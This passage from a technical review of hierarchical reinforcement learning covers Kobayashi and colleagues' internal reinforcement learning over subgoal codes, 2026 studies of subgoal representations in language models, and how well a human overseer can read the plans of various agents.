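### Reinforcement learning over the codes

Kobayashi and colleagues then used a method they call internal reinforcement learning to train an agent to choose subgoals. A new recurrent policy replaced the part of the metacontroller that received future information. This policy reads the base model's activity and picks a code, which stays in place until the gate opens. Only the new policy learns at this stage. Its reward is 1 for completing the whole sequence and 0 otherwise.

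The grid-world test shows what this saves. If each code led reliably to one of the four subgoals, random choices would produce the right sequence of six about once in 4⁶ = 4,096 attempts. When the base model sampled one primitive action at a time, it succeeded only about once in a million attempts. Internal reinforcement learning reached a high success rate in both environments, while all four alternatives failed to learn within a million episodes:

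| Method | What it chooses | Base model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reinforcement learning | A code, held until the gate opens | Pretrained and frozen | High success rate |
| Standard fine-tuning | One primitive action at a time | Pretrained, then trained on reward | Too few successes to learn from |
| CompILE | A code for each segment | Pretrained, then trained further | Near zero |
| No holding | A new code at every step | Pretrained and frozen | Better start, but failed to learn |
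| Co-trained | A code, held until the gate opens | Trained together with the metacontroller | Near zero |

CompILE, an older method, also learns skills from unlabelled recordings, but it uses the observations instead of a pretrained model's activity. Kobayashi and colleagues adapted CompILE to their own architecture.

The version without holding is the most informative comparison for temporal abstraction. It succeeded relatively often at the start, so choosing codes instead of actions improved exploration even when each code lasted only one step. But it could not build on those successes, because it had to learn from one reward at the end which of many codes had been good, whereas the full method had only a few choices to evaluate. Holding codes therefore seems to have helped with credit assignment here, beyond any benefit for exploration. However, this version had also learned its codes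 without holding them, so the codes themselves may have been worse.

Liu and Jing's results do not contradict this, because they found that holding an option can help during training but hurt afterwards. The Kobayashi experiments did not test whether the trained agent would do better if it could switch codes at any time.

### Why the base model had to stay frozen

When the base model and the metacontroller trained together, the gate opened once, at the very beginning, for most values of α in both environments. A single code then applied to the whole journey. The robot's base model had started from its pretrained weights, so pretraining alone did not preserve the division into subgoals.

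One likely reason is that a single code for the whole task takes fewer bits than a separate code for each subgoal. The grid world had 16 training tasks, so four bits are enough to identify one, while naming three subgoals separately, with four possibilities each, takes up to six. If the base model is still being trained, it can learn to produce the whole sequence of subgoals from the shorter code. A frozen model can't learn to do this, but it already represented the current subgoal, so the metacontroller could improve its predictions using the least information by sending a new code whenever the subgoal changed.

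A code for a whole training task doesn't help with a test task that puts the same parts in a new order. This failure resembles the option-critic's collapse into one option that does everything. Freezing the lower level hurt HIRO's performance, but it worked for Kobayashi and colleagues in tasks where the recordings already contained every movement the test required. That condition may not hold elsewhere.

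### How far the result reaches

These worlds suit the method unusually well because the researchers built every task from a few subgoals that could come in any order. In most real tasks, the end of a subgoal is harder to define, and how an agent completes one can affect the next. Each environment had only one test sequence, although the positions of the colours and walls changed, and the researchers chose each method's settings by its performance on that sequence.

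The method also depends on expert recordings. The base model still contained subgoals when the experts sometimes acted at random, but the metacontroller was worse at finding them, so Kobayashi and colleagues gave it cleaner recordings. The test task was new, but the policy that chose the codes was trained on it for many episodes, so the full method shows fast learning on a recombined task. The zero-shot result comes from the experiment with hand-picked matrices.

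The comparisons did not include an agent explicitly given the correct subgoals, which would have shown how much performance the method loses by having to discover them. They also did not include a recurrent agent with fast and slow layers, so the study does not show which of the two designs performs better.

### Language models

Kobayashi and colleagues suggest applying their method to reasoning in language models. In 2026, researchers found related structure in these models, mostly by other methods. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, studied a 32-billion-parameter coding model that had to write programs with two to four subtasks, such as checking a list for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads whose combined output represents the next subtask. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that gather information from earlier text.

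They fed this output into a separate run of the same model and asked it to describe the operation. The description matched the upcoming code about 60% of the time for output taken at the end of the previous line, and at least 90% of the time for output taken at the indentation just before the new code. These percentages may be too high, because another language model judged the matches and gave credit for partial ones. When they inserted the output from a Python program into a C++ program, the model usually wrote the same operation in C++, so the representation was not tied to particular words.

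The same representation stayed recognisable while the model wrote the code for that subtask. An LSTM could do this by storing values in its recurrent state, but a transformer has no such state to carry from one word to the next. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model recomputes its subgoal at each step by comparing the task description with the code written so far. To test this, they changed what the heads read from the description while the model was partway through a subtask, and it switched to a different subtask.

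A subgoal can thus last for many steps without any stored variable, as long as the model can still read the text. In contrast, clearing DRC's memory seriously impaired it even though the whole board was still visible. The prompts in the coding study listed every subtask, so the experiments show how a model keeps track of subgoals it is given, not whether it can discover its own.

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes work by Wang and colleagues in which language models trained by reinforcement learning first consolidated basic procedures, then improved mainly at high-level planning. In *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026), another language model trained by reinforcement learning learned when to switch from written reasoning to a step of hidden computation, and a linear probe could detect the switch from the model's late layers. The switch acts a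 little like Kobayashi's gate, but it starts a different kind of computation instead of selecting a subgoal.

### What a human overseer can read

An explicit hierarchy tells an overseer where to look, but not necessarily what the subgoal means:

| System | Where the subgoal or plan is | How a person could read it |
|---|---|---|
| h-DQN | A named object on the screen | Directly |
| HIRO | A change in position and joint angles | Directly, with the robot's coordinates |
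| Director | A state of the world model | By having the world model turn it into an image |
| Option-critic | The number of an option | By watching what the agent does while that option runs |
| FeUdal Networks | A direction in a learned space | By comparing it with the situations the agent moves towards |
| Internal reinforcement learning | A code of eight numbers | By running the code and seeing where the agent goes |
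| DRC | Path channels, which nobody designed | Directly, once researchers have identified the channels |

Kobayashi and colleagues had to experiment to interpret their codes. They let the robot act on random codes, noted which colour it reached, and reused the code that had been active at the time. Inserting a code for a colour partway through a new episode raised the share of runs that reached that colour from 23% to 36%, and from 10% to 24% for a transition that never occurred in training. The codes carried meaning from one situation to another, but an overseer who relied on a code meaning "go to blue" to predict the robot's behaviour would often be wrong.

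DRC's implicit plan is easier to read than some explicit subgoals, largely because its memory has the same layout as the board. Finding the plan still took several studies, and the researchers needed a good idea of what to look for. They could not label 21 of the 96 channels. A network without this kind of layout, like OpenAI Five's LSTM, may be much harder to interpret.

Intervention can also test explicit subgoals, since a lower level may not follow the goal it receives. If someone changes the goal and the agent carries on as before, the goal variable is a poor guide to what the agent will do. Similarly, DRC's "next box" reading was often correct, so an overseer could have used it to see which box the agent was likely to push, but changing the reading would rarely have stopped the agent.
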